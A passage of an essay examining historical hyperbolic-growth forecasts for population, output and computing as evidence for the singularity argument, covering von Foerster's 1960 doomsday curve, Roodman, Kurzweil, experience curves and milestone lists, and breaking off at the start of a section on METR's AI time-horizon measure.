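In records going back thousands of years, world population and world output have both tended to grow faster as they got larger. This is the best historical evidence for the third premise of the singularity argument, that growth feeds back into itself and speeds up. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to both since 1960, and enough time has passed to check one of the resulting forecasts.

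### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, doubted that the S-curve applies to people. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly adds less to the population's growth as the bottle fills up. The researchers thought people might do the opposite, because they communicate and form coalitions until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, the growth rate rises with the size of the population.

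They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and let the data determine k. The solution is

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t^* - t)^k}$$

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) fitted the curve N = K/(t* − t)^k to 24 published estimates of world population, N, for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.990 and K = 1.79 × 10¹¹. It put t*, the date when the curve reaches infinity, at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. On this curve, population grows at a rate proportional to N^r, where the feedback exponent r is 1 + 1/k, or about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time left before t*.

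The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026. The three researchers estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In calendar years, they extrapolated only 4% beyond their last observation, but the curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

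The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Recorded, billions | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For more than thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday date. The formula's figure overtook the population soon afterwards, and the gap has grown ever since. In early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the UN estimate reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* is about 8.3 billion.

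Growth rates departed from the formula much earlier than the totals did. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula predicted only 1.7% for 1968, so the population was growing faster than predicted. By 1980 the predicted rate was above 2.1%, which the world has not reached since. Slower growth then took about fifteen years to erase the population's lead over the formula. Someone checking only the totals in 1990 would have thought the formula still worked well, although the process it described had ended two decades earlier.

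Neither famine nor crowding caused the slowdown. Von Foerster and colleagues had joked that people's great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just above two children, and mentioned taxes on larger families as one way to do this. World fertility is now about 2.2 children per woman, close to what they recommended, without any worldwide control mechanism.

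### A peak in place of the infinity

The hyperbola has found a new use as a forecast of decline. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. (Yakovenko also explains the choice of day in the 1960 paper: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.) From 1700 to 2000 the data follow a hyperbola that would become infinite in 2030. After 2000 the population falls below this curve, so Yakovenko rounds off the infinity with a formula familiar from quantum physics:

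$$N(t) = \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t^* - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Here t* is still 2030, C is 263 billion person-years and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. As t approaches t*, τ stops the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, and then declines.

On the hyperbola, the time the population would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its current growth rate equals the number of years left until the singularity at t*. Yakovenko argues that the curve rounds off because this time cannot shrink much below a human lifespan. In the rounded formula, it never falls below 64 years.

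The argument explains why the hyperbola must fail, but not why population should then decline. The rounded curve is symmetric, so on it the population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had earlier rounded the hyperbola so that population levels off. Yakovenko rejects that version with good reason, because it puts the largest yearly increase at the singularity date, and the actual yearly increases began to shrink around the turn of the century. But ruling out Kapitza's curve doesn't rule out other ways of levelling off, or establish a symmetric fall.

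The fitted date is also unstable. A year before the paper appeared, Yakovenko (2024) gave a talk, *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, that put the peak in 2026, at slightly more than 8 billion. The UN's current estimate of 8.3 billion is already above the paper's maximum, though the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used are slightly lower. This curve puts its peak close to the end of the data, like those fitted S-curves that put their midpoint close to the present.

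The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) forecast a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. One reason for the delay is the population's age structure, which a curve for the total cannot represent. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research explains in Rhein-Zeitung that large generations are now reaching childbearing age. Births therefore stay high for a while even though each woman has fewer children, and people are also living longer. For the population to peak in 2030, deaths would have to overtake births within four years, which is very unlikely without a catastrophe.

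Official forecasts have moved in Yakovenko's direction, though. The UN (2024) expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that world fertility will drop below 2.1 children per woman, the level needed for a stable population in the long run, in about 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has probably fallen below replacement already, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056. Yakovenko had already argued that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That's fair, but any forecaster who expected a peak this century could say the same, so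 the argument doesn't support the formula.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a formula and only a loose story about coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which uses population estimates reaching back a million years. In his model each person has some fixed chance of thinking of something useful. Once somebody has the idea, everyone can use it, because an idea, unlike a field or a plough, does not run out when more people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population:

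$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cP$$

Here A is the level of technology, P is the population and c is a constant.

The second half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so output is A·P^α with α below 1, and each additional person adds less than the one before. If people have more children whenever they can feed them, output per head always returns to the subsistence level. Better technology then leads to more people and leaves living standards where they were. With output per head constant, A is proportional to P^(1−α), so A's growth rate is (1 − α) times that of P. Substituting this into the first equation gives

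$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}\,P^2$$

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, almost the same as in the 1960 fit. Kremer's estimates from the population record were also close to 2.

Kremer also used a test that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated groups of people who then had no contact for millennia. If more people have more ideas, the largest group should have advanced furthest. By 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. This order fits the prediction, but it comes from only five places, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

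The model explains why growth could accelerate for thousands of years without anyone becoming much richer. Growth stays hyperbolic only as long as more people produce more ideas and those ideas lead to more people.

### Three eras of steady growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of exponentials. He fitted three "modes", each with its own constant doubling time, to estimates of world output going back two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The last figure is faster than the world economy has actually grown, because in Hanson's model today's economy is still a mixture of farming and industry. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019.

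The growth rate need not rise within any of these modes. Growth accelerates only when a new mode takes over from an old one, much as a fast-growing sector comes to dominate a slow-growing total. Hanson's forecast is still about as extreme as the hyperbolic ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting had, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this might happen within a century, but he acknowledged that the evidence was weak. He was extrapolating from two transitions, the first of which happened before anyone kept records.

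### Output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman, whose model projects infinite output in 2047, wanted to know whether randomness could explain the bumps in the record and perhaps remove the infinity. He chose output over population because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE, well after humans evolved language, which let inventions spread by word of mouth.

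The first figure, $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of what one person needs to subsist. Output then rises to $741 billion by 1820, doubling about every 1,300 years on average, and to $73.6 trillion by 2019, doubling every 30 years on average. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early output figures are largely population estimates converted to dollars and can't independently confirm the population record.

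In Roodman's equation, the growth rate of output Y has a systematic part and a random part:

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^B + \text{random shocks}$$

The feedback exponent r is 1 + B, so apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. A plague that halves output also slows growth for generations, while a lucky run of inventions makes the next invention come sooner. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, which makes r about 1.55. Each doubling of output then takes about 0.68 times as long as the last.

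Roodman simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. They resemble real history, including setbacks he calls "statistical Black Deaths", but their timing varies. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. When he ran 10,000 simulations, actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. That is a good fit, although he had estimated the equation from the same data.

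Adding randomness to the equation did not remove the infinity. The chance that a history starting in 10,000 BCE never explodes is one in 100 million, and the median date of the explosion is 1527. For histories starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for future shocks and errors in estimating the parameters but, as Roodman says in a footnote, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

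He also tested the equation on data he hadn't used to fit it. For 1820, for instance, he fitted the equation to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the equation each time to include growth up to the previous date. If the equation were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among the 14 dates he tested would be only about one in a hundred. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

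The four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low. In the smooth version of the equation, which leaves out the shocks, output can become infinite in 2047 with r at 1.55 only if it grows by about 5% a year on average from 2000 to 2019, and by 6.5% a year at the end of that period. It actually doubled over those 19 years, which is about 3.7% a year. If growth is 3.7% in 2019 and r stays at 1.55, output becomes infinite in about 2069, outside Roodman's range. So the forecast of 2047 relies on growth returning to a long-run trend that it had been departing from for thirty years.

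### One curve or several revolutions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed this work in 2020 and was not convinced that past growth follows a single accelerating curve. His simplest objection is that population figures before 1800 are guesses for most of the world. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used set of historical estimates, as jokingly admitting that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

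Garfinkel also estimated B from population figures that stop in 1700. His interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the earlier record is compatible with exponential growth. If so, much of the statistical evidence for acceleration comes from a single event, industrialization.

He prefers to think of that event as a change in kind. Farmers could accumulate land, animals and tools in a way that people on the move could not. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research, which farming societies lacked. Countries today also grow at very different rates for reasons that have little to do with their size, and growth can surge when a country gets rid of an obstacle such as bad government. Perhaps most of the world had such obstacles until a few centuries ago. Some of the acceleration after 1500 may have been a fluke. Potatoes and maize from the Americas let Europe,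 Asia and Africa feed more people, but those crops could be introduced only once.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, defended the early acceleration with a rough calculation. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced a 13,000-fold increase over the preceding 10,000 years. The usual estimates imply something nearer fiftyfold, and they are surely not wrong by a factor of hundreds, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But Christiano conceded that the industrial transition may have begun by 1500, and that the figure for the year 0 could be wrong by half. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is close enough to the estimates that there may have been no acceleration.

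Roodman first replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate roughly proportional to output, which means B = 1, and then rejected it. But any positive B leads to a singularity, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. This is correct, but it is a weaker answer to the estimate from data before 1700, because the interval around that estimate includes zero and negative values as well as positive ones. Roodman also complained that Garfinkel, like most people in the debate, hadn't specified what kind of random errors he expected around his curves.

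Roodman largely agreed about the revolutions. His own test had rejected the idea that the nineteenth century was noise around a smooth trend, and he called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. But he denied that this makes a singularity less likely, and Hanson's modes illustrate why. Suppose each new mode doubles output 140 times as fast as the last and gives way to the next after eight doublings. Industry would last about fifty years at its full speed, the next mode about four months, the one after that less than a day, and the next about ten minutes. The durations of infinitely many such modes add up to a finite total, so output would still reach infinity in a finite time, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

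Hanson's sequence continues only if new revolutions keep coming, and nobody in the debate had a theory of what produces them. Roodman pointed out that no known simple equation has solutions that grow in episodes. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. If that's right, the sequence ends with industry, and future growth will be exponential or slower.

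Yakovenko's fits partly support both sides. Before 3000 BCE he finds exponential growth, with a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years. Growth then accelerates gently until 1700, along a curve that would reach infinity in 3130. Around 1693 the population switches to the curve that would reach infinity in 2030, and the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. This looks like Garfinkel's industrial break, with some of Roodman's acceleration before it. However, the figures before 1800 come from the same kind of historical guesswork, so a better fit to them is only modest evidence of what happened. Roodman himself acknowledged that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might be no better than an ordinary argument.

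Garfinkel came to consider the two accounts about equally plausible. Christiano thought the dispute made little difference to forecasts. On either account, growth has sped up enormously before, so anyone who assumes the next century must resemble the last is ignoring most of history. When Christiano considered whether history implies another acceleration soon, he answered "maybe, maybe not". That seems about right for evidence from two or three transitions, and it is much less definite than a median date of 2047.

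### When ideas stopped producing more people

In a demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow decades later, with rapid population growth in between. The world is now late in this process. According to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, the average birth rate has fallen from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below 2.

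For most of history, better technology led to more people, which is the second link in Kremer's loop. In the last century or so, as Roodman notes, this pattern has reversed in most of the world, and women have fewer children as living standards rise. No one could have predicted the reversal by fitting a curve to the record up to 1958. The 1960 formula depended on people continuing to respond to being better off as they had before.

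The consequences for technology can be large, even if the first link survives and each person keeps producing ideas at the old rate. Suppose today's population improves technology by 1.5% a year, and technology's growth rate stays proportional to the number of people:

| Population from now on | Technology from now on |
|---|---|
| Rises with technology, as in Kremer's model | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |
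| Grows 1% a year regardless of technology | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
| Stays constant | Exponential, 1.5% a year |
| Shrinks 1% a year | Levels off at about 4.5 times today's level |

In the last row, the growth rate starts at 1.5% and declines by 1% of itself each year. All the future growth, added up in logarithms, comes to 0.015/0.01, or 1.5, so the quantity levels off at about e^1.5, or 4.5, times its starting value. Many economic models of growth through new ideas leave this case out because they assume that the population is constant or growing.

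*1960* (Alexander, 2019) concludes that slower population growth cancelled the singularity that von Foerster's curve had pointed to. It describes an earlier loop in which people produced technology and technology produced people. The machines of the Industrial Revolution partly made up for the slower population growth, but not enough to keep the acceleration going.

Slower population growth could explain most of the recent shortfall in output growth. The smooth version of Roodman's equation implies that world output should have grown by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but it grew by 3.7%. Population growth had fallen by about a percentage point since 1968. Without that fall, output would have grown by about 4.7% a year if income per head had risen just as fast. That is a big assumption, because a larger population might have slowed income growth by leaving less capital and land for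 each person, or sped it up by producing more inventors.

But output can feed back into technology without more births. A richer society can train a larger share of its people as researchers and buy them better equipment, which is partly why Roodman chose output as his measure. That share can't exceed 100%, however, so this only postpones the problem if the population is shrinking. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, whose number could then grow with output as the population once did. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion. We can't tell from the historical record how strong this new feedback would be, because all the researchers in it were human.

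## Computing, other technologies and lists of milestones

The price of a calculation measures technology more directly than population or output does, and Kurzweil's forecasts depend heavily on it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) plots the inflation-adjusted computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census.

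### Kurzweil's law

The 49 machines used five types of hardware in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Their speed per dollar curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth rate would have produced a straight line. Kurzweil estimated that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019. He thought each type of hardware improved along an S-curve and that a new type took over when progress slowed. The next type, he thought, would probably be three-dimensional circuits.

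He attributes the pattern to feedback, since better computers help engineers to design the next ones. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That gives ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds that spending on computing grows exponentially too:

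$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,e^{ht}\,W$$

The growth rate of knowledge is ce^(ht), where c is a constant and h is the growth rate of spending. This rate depends on the date, not on how much people already know. It rises because Kurzweil assumes that budgets will keep growing. The feedback between computers and knowledge would, by itself, produce growth only at a constant rate. He argues that cheaper computing attracts more spending, but his equations don't include that link.

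His formula for the twentieth-century data, with S as calculations per second per $1,000, is

$$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11$$

This is a double exponential, which accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Its doubling time shrinks from 3.6 years in 1910 to 1.2 years in 2000 and, after 2015, to less than a year. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, with the singularity following by 2045.

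### Two centuries of calculation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, uses a larger sample of 253 devices and includes pencil-and-paper arithmetic. He estimates that the computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys rose about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Very little of this growth happened before the Second World War, when the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person working by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120.

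In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the price record to 2022 for central processors (CPUs), the chips that run most ordinary programs, and graphics processors (GPUs), chips that developers also use for AI. The table converts their rates and Nordhaus's to ordinary percentages and compares them with Kurzweil's formula. Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips, so small differences between their rates mean little.

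| Period | What was priced | Yearly fall in cost | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculating devices | 0.6% | Over a century | About 3 years |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 36% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 35% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 30% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 19% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
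| 1985–1995 | Computers | 52% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 46% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 19% | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 28% | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 3% | 21 years | 1.0 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 17% | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |

Nordhaus's figures show a jump in the mid-1940s, forty years of gradual slowing that he could not explain, and a second jump around 1985. Kurzweil's first doubling time, three years for 1910 to 1950, averages decades of slow mechanical progress with the beginning of electronic computing, so an abrupt change looks like part of a smooth acceleration. The result also depends on which machines and dates a researcher picks. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper, puts the doubling time at seven years for 1890 to 1960, although its figure of one year by the 1990s matches Kurzweil's.

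Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the curve more formally. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century, and kept only the record-breaking points. They fitted the curve

$$y(t) = \left[1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right]^{1/\lambda}$$

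which becomes an exponential as λ approaches zero. Differentiating it gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), so the feedback exponent r is 1 − λ. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, which puts r above 1, even though the researchers allowed errors to carry over from one date to the next. The fitted curves become infinite at finite dates, but the uncertainty was too large for those dates to mean anything.

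However, other accelerating curves fitted about as well. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to choose between the curves. So one constant growth rate can't describe the whole record, but a single jump in that rate fits it as well as continuous acceleration does. The data came from a database published in 2006, so they miss nearly all of the slowdown in the fall of chip prices.

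### The slowdown since 2005

Smaller transistors used to need proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more onto a chip without overheating it. Power needs stopped falling in proportion around 2004, and clock speeds stalled. Performance per dollar kept improving, but more slowly after 2005 and more slowly still after 2015. The 3% figure for CPUs in the table exaggerates the second slowdown, because costs rose on one of the four benchmarks that Coyle and Hampton averaged. Without that benchmark, costs fell by about 9% a year. They also combined CPUs and GPUs in a single index, which fell by between 4% and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022, depending on how quickly they assumed computing had moved to GPUs. With the fastest assumed move, the index fell almost as quickly after 2015 as before.

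Kurzweil's formula gives a 156-fold increase in computing per dollar between 2015 and 2022, but even GPUs improved less than fourfold. The gap is partly because Coyle and Hampton count only single-precision arithmetic. AI developers have gained more by using shorter numbers, which newer chips process much faster, but they can halve the length of a number only a few times.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too early. In late 2022 Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ single-precision calculations per second, a few hundred times less than his figure for a brain. His forecast that supercomputers would reach that figure by 2010 was closer, as China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013. That target was easier to reach because a government can get a faster supercomputer by spending more.

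The slowdown also makes the date depend much more on his estimate of the brain's computing speed. In the 2005 appendix, he mentions that a detailed simulation of every neuron might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his main estimate. Under his formula, using the higher figure delays the date by less than nine years. At the pace of GPUs since 2015, the delay would be 37 years.

Kurzweil also wrote that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber give several counterexamples in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The capacity of DRAM memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard-drive prices fell exponentially for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011, and then stayed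 comparatively flat for some time.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Technologies outside computing also get cheaper, and forecasters describe this with two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed his rule in 1936, based on the cost of making airplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only improvements in how a fixed design was manufactured, but later researchers applied the rule more widely. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that Ford's Model T followed it quite well.

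With C for the cost of a unit and X for cumulative production, the two laws are

$$\text{Moore: } C = C_0\,e^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } C = C_1\,X^{-w}$$

If cumulative production X grows exponentially at rate g, so that X is proportional to e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with m = wg. If production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 10% a year, both as continuous rates, then w is 1/3, and each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 21%. The data can't be used to separate the effect of time from the effect of production, because the two rise together.

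The two laws make different predictions if production growth changes. If it fell from 30% to 15% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs would fall by 5% a year instead of 10%, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling by 10%. A government that subsidizes production to make a technology cheaper is relying on something like Wright's law.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used past data to test the forecasts of six proposed laws for 62 technologies, mostly from the energy, chemical and information technology industries. Farmer and Lafond later tested Moore's law in much the same way. Wright's law did best of the six, and Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found a slight advantage for Wright's law, and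 the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon. The 2013 study measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error rose linearly with the horizon, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grows roughly with the square of the horizon once the horizon is long. In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, the typical error grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the horizon over long periods. In either case, a forecaster who knows the past rate can predict costs a few years ahead with useful accuracy, but can say much less about costs several decades ahead.

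Wright's law contains a feedback loop of its own, since lower prices raise sales and higher sales lower prices. Suppose a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by ε%, and nothing else affects demand. Sales are then proportional to C^(−ε), and they are also the rate at which cumulative production grows:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = kX^{w\varepsilon}$$

The feedback exponent is wε. If w is 1/3, growth is hyperbolic only if a 1% price cut raises sales by more than 3%. If demand is less responsive, the loop alone produces growth that slows down, and any steady exponential fall in cost must also have another cause, such as rising incomes or new uses.

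### Steady rates and S-curves

In the available data, improvement in most of these technologies neither speeds up nor levels off. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, which assumed a steady rate of improvement, were only slightly too optimistic even at the longest horizons. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier studies and similarly concludes that the long-run trend is a noisy exponential, though short stretches can look like S-curves. However, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited in doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, observe that improvement in a particular area tends to follow an S-curve.

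Particle accelerators show that a succession of S-curves can sustain exponential growth for decades and then stall. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type of accelerator reached a ceiling and a new type took over, so that the highest available energy grew by a factor of ten billion in sixty years, doubling about every 1.8 years. But the Large Hadron Collider has held the record since 2009, long enough for nine doublings at the earlier rate.

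Researchers also have long price series mainly for technologies that people kept buying, so the databases probably overstate how reliably technology improves. Even if the databases are accurate, they support the first premise of the singularity argument, that technology compounds, but not the third, that its growth rate rises. Information technology improved at an accelerating rate during the twentieth century, but the improvement in chip prices has since slowed.

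### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest claim, made in 2001, is that the pace of progress as a whole doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That total counts each decade at the pace reached by its end. A smooth rise gives about 14,800 years. Progress as a whole has no price, so he used the time between major events to measure its pace. Early cells took billions of years to develop, the first technologies tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few.

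His 2005 book plots such events on a chart where both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of about twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution. Each gap was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, so the turning points converged on a single date, which he estimated in 2005 as 2004, give or take 15 years. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. The curve for Kurzweil's list reached infinity in 2029, and the curve for Panov's in 2027. Korotayev thought these dates probably marked the point at which the pace of change would begin to slow, and he did not expect an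 explosion then.

The usual objection is that people remember and list recent events in more detail. Historians may list the personal computer and the web separately but treat the beginning of farming as one event, although it involved hundreds of inventions over thousands of years. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose exactly one important event happens every century. Someone compiling a list includes the latest event, from 100 years ago, then those from 300 and 900 years ago, and so on, leaving out the events in between.

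| Listed event, years ago | Years until the next listed event | Logarithm of years ago | Logarithm of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,300 | 16,200 | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| 8,100 | 5,400 | 3.91 | 3.73 |
| 2,700 | 1,800 | 3.43 | 3.26 |
| 900 | 600 | 2.95 | 2.78 |
| 300 | 200 | 2.48 | 2.30 |

Both logarithms fall by 0.48 from each row to the next, so the points form a straight line, even though the events did not accelerate. The list leaves out 161 events between its first two entries and only one between its last two. A complete list would have given a horizontal line, because every gap would be 100 years.

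In this example each gap is two-thirds of the event's age, so the gaps shrink to zero at the date when someone compiles the list. A person who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have found the gaps shrinking to zero in that year. This kind of selection would produce an estimate like Panov's, which came within a year of his own publication. Korotayev's dates are about two decades after the lists, which fits the explanation less well, but that is a tiny difference in a fit that covers billions of years.

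Kurzweil replies that independently compiled lists agree. He plotted fifteen, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in each. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it is a much weaker answer to the objection about memory. The compilers all lived at about the same time, learned from overlapping histories and knew more about recent centuries than about distant ones, so they would all tend to list recent events in more detail.

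Older lists would be a better test. If the gaps between milestones in encyclopedias from 1800 and 1900 converged on each encyclopedia's own publication date, the convergence would be an effect of perspective. Kurzweil would have strong evidence if the gaps converged on the twenty-first century instead.

Selection is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. Archaeologists have found, from the tools themselves rather than anyone's memory of events, that stone hand axes changed little over more than a million years. Technology clearly changes faster now than it did then, but the same was true in 1900. Lists of milestones depend too much on who compiled them to show how fast the pace is rising or where it leads.

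### Modis's forecast of slower change

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same material. In 2002 he combined thirteen lists into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil later used for one of his charts. Modis assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance was the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. Shorter gaps therefore meant more change per milestone. He fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the result and preferred the S-curve, which put the peak rate of change around 1990. He predicted that change would slow down from then on.

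Twenty years later Modis reported that the exponential would have produced five new milestones by then and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next two at about 2033 and 2078. The first date is still seven years away, so the forecast hasn't failed, but it is hard to say that it has succeeded. Modis himself decided that smartphones and gene editing did not qualify, and he had set no rule in advance for what would. People can also take decades to recognise a milestone, and this alone may make the most recent years of a list look empty.

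Modis tended to set limits too low when he gave numbers that others can check. For example, his ceiling for world population is below the peak that the UN now expects. The slower fall in chip prices since 2005 is better evidence for his view, but it concerns only one technology, and he was forecasting change in general.

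## Measures of AI capability

Chip prices show how much calculation a dollar buys, but not what an AI system can do with it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure this ability directly by estimating the length of the tasks a given system can complete half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a human would need to do it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these estimates the most famous in AI.

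### From test results to a time horizon

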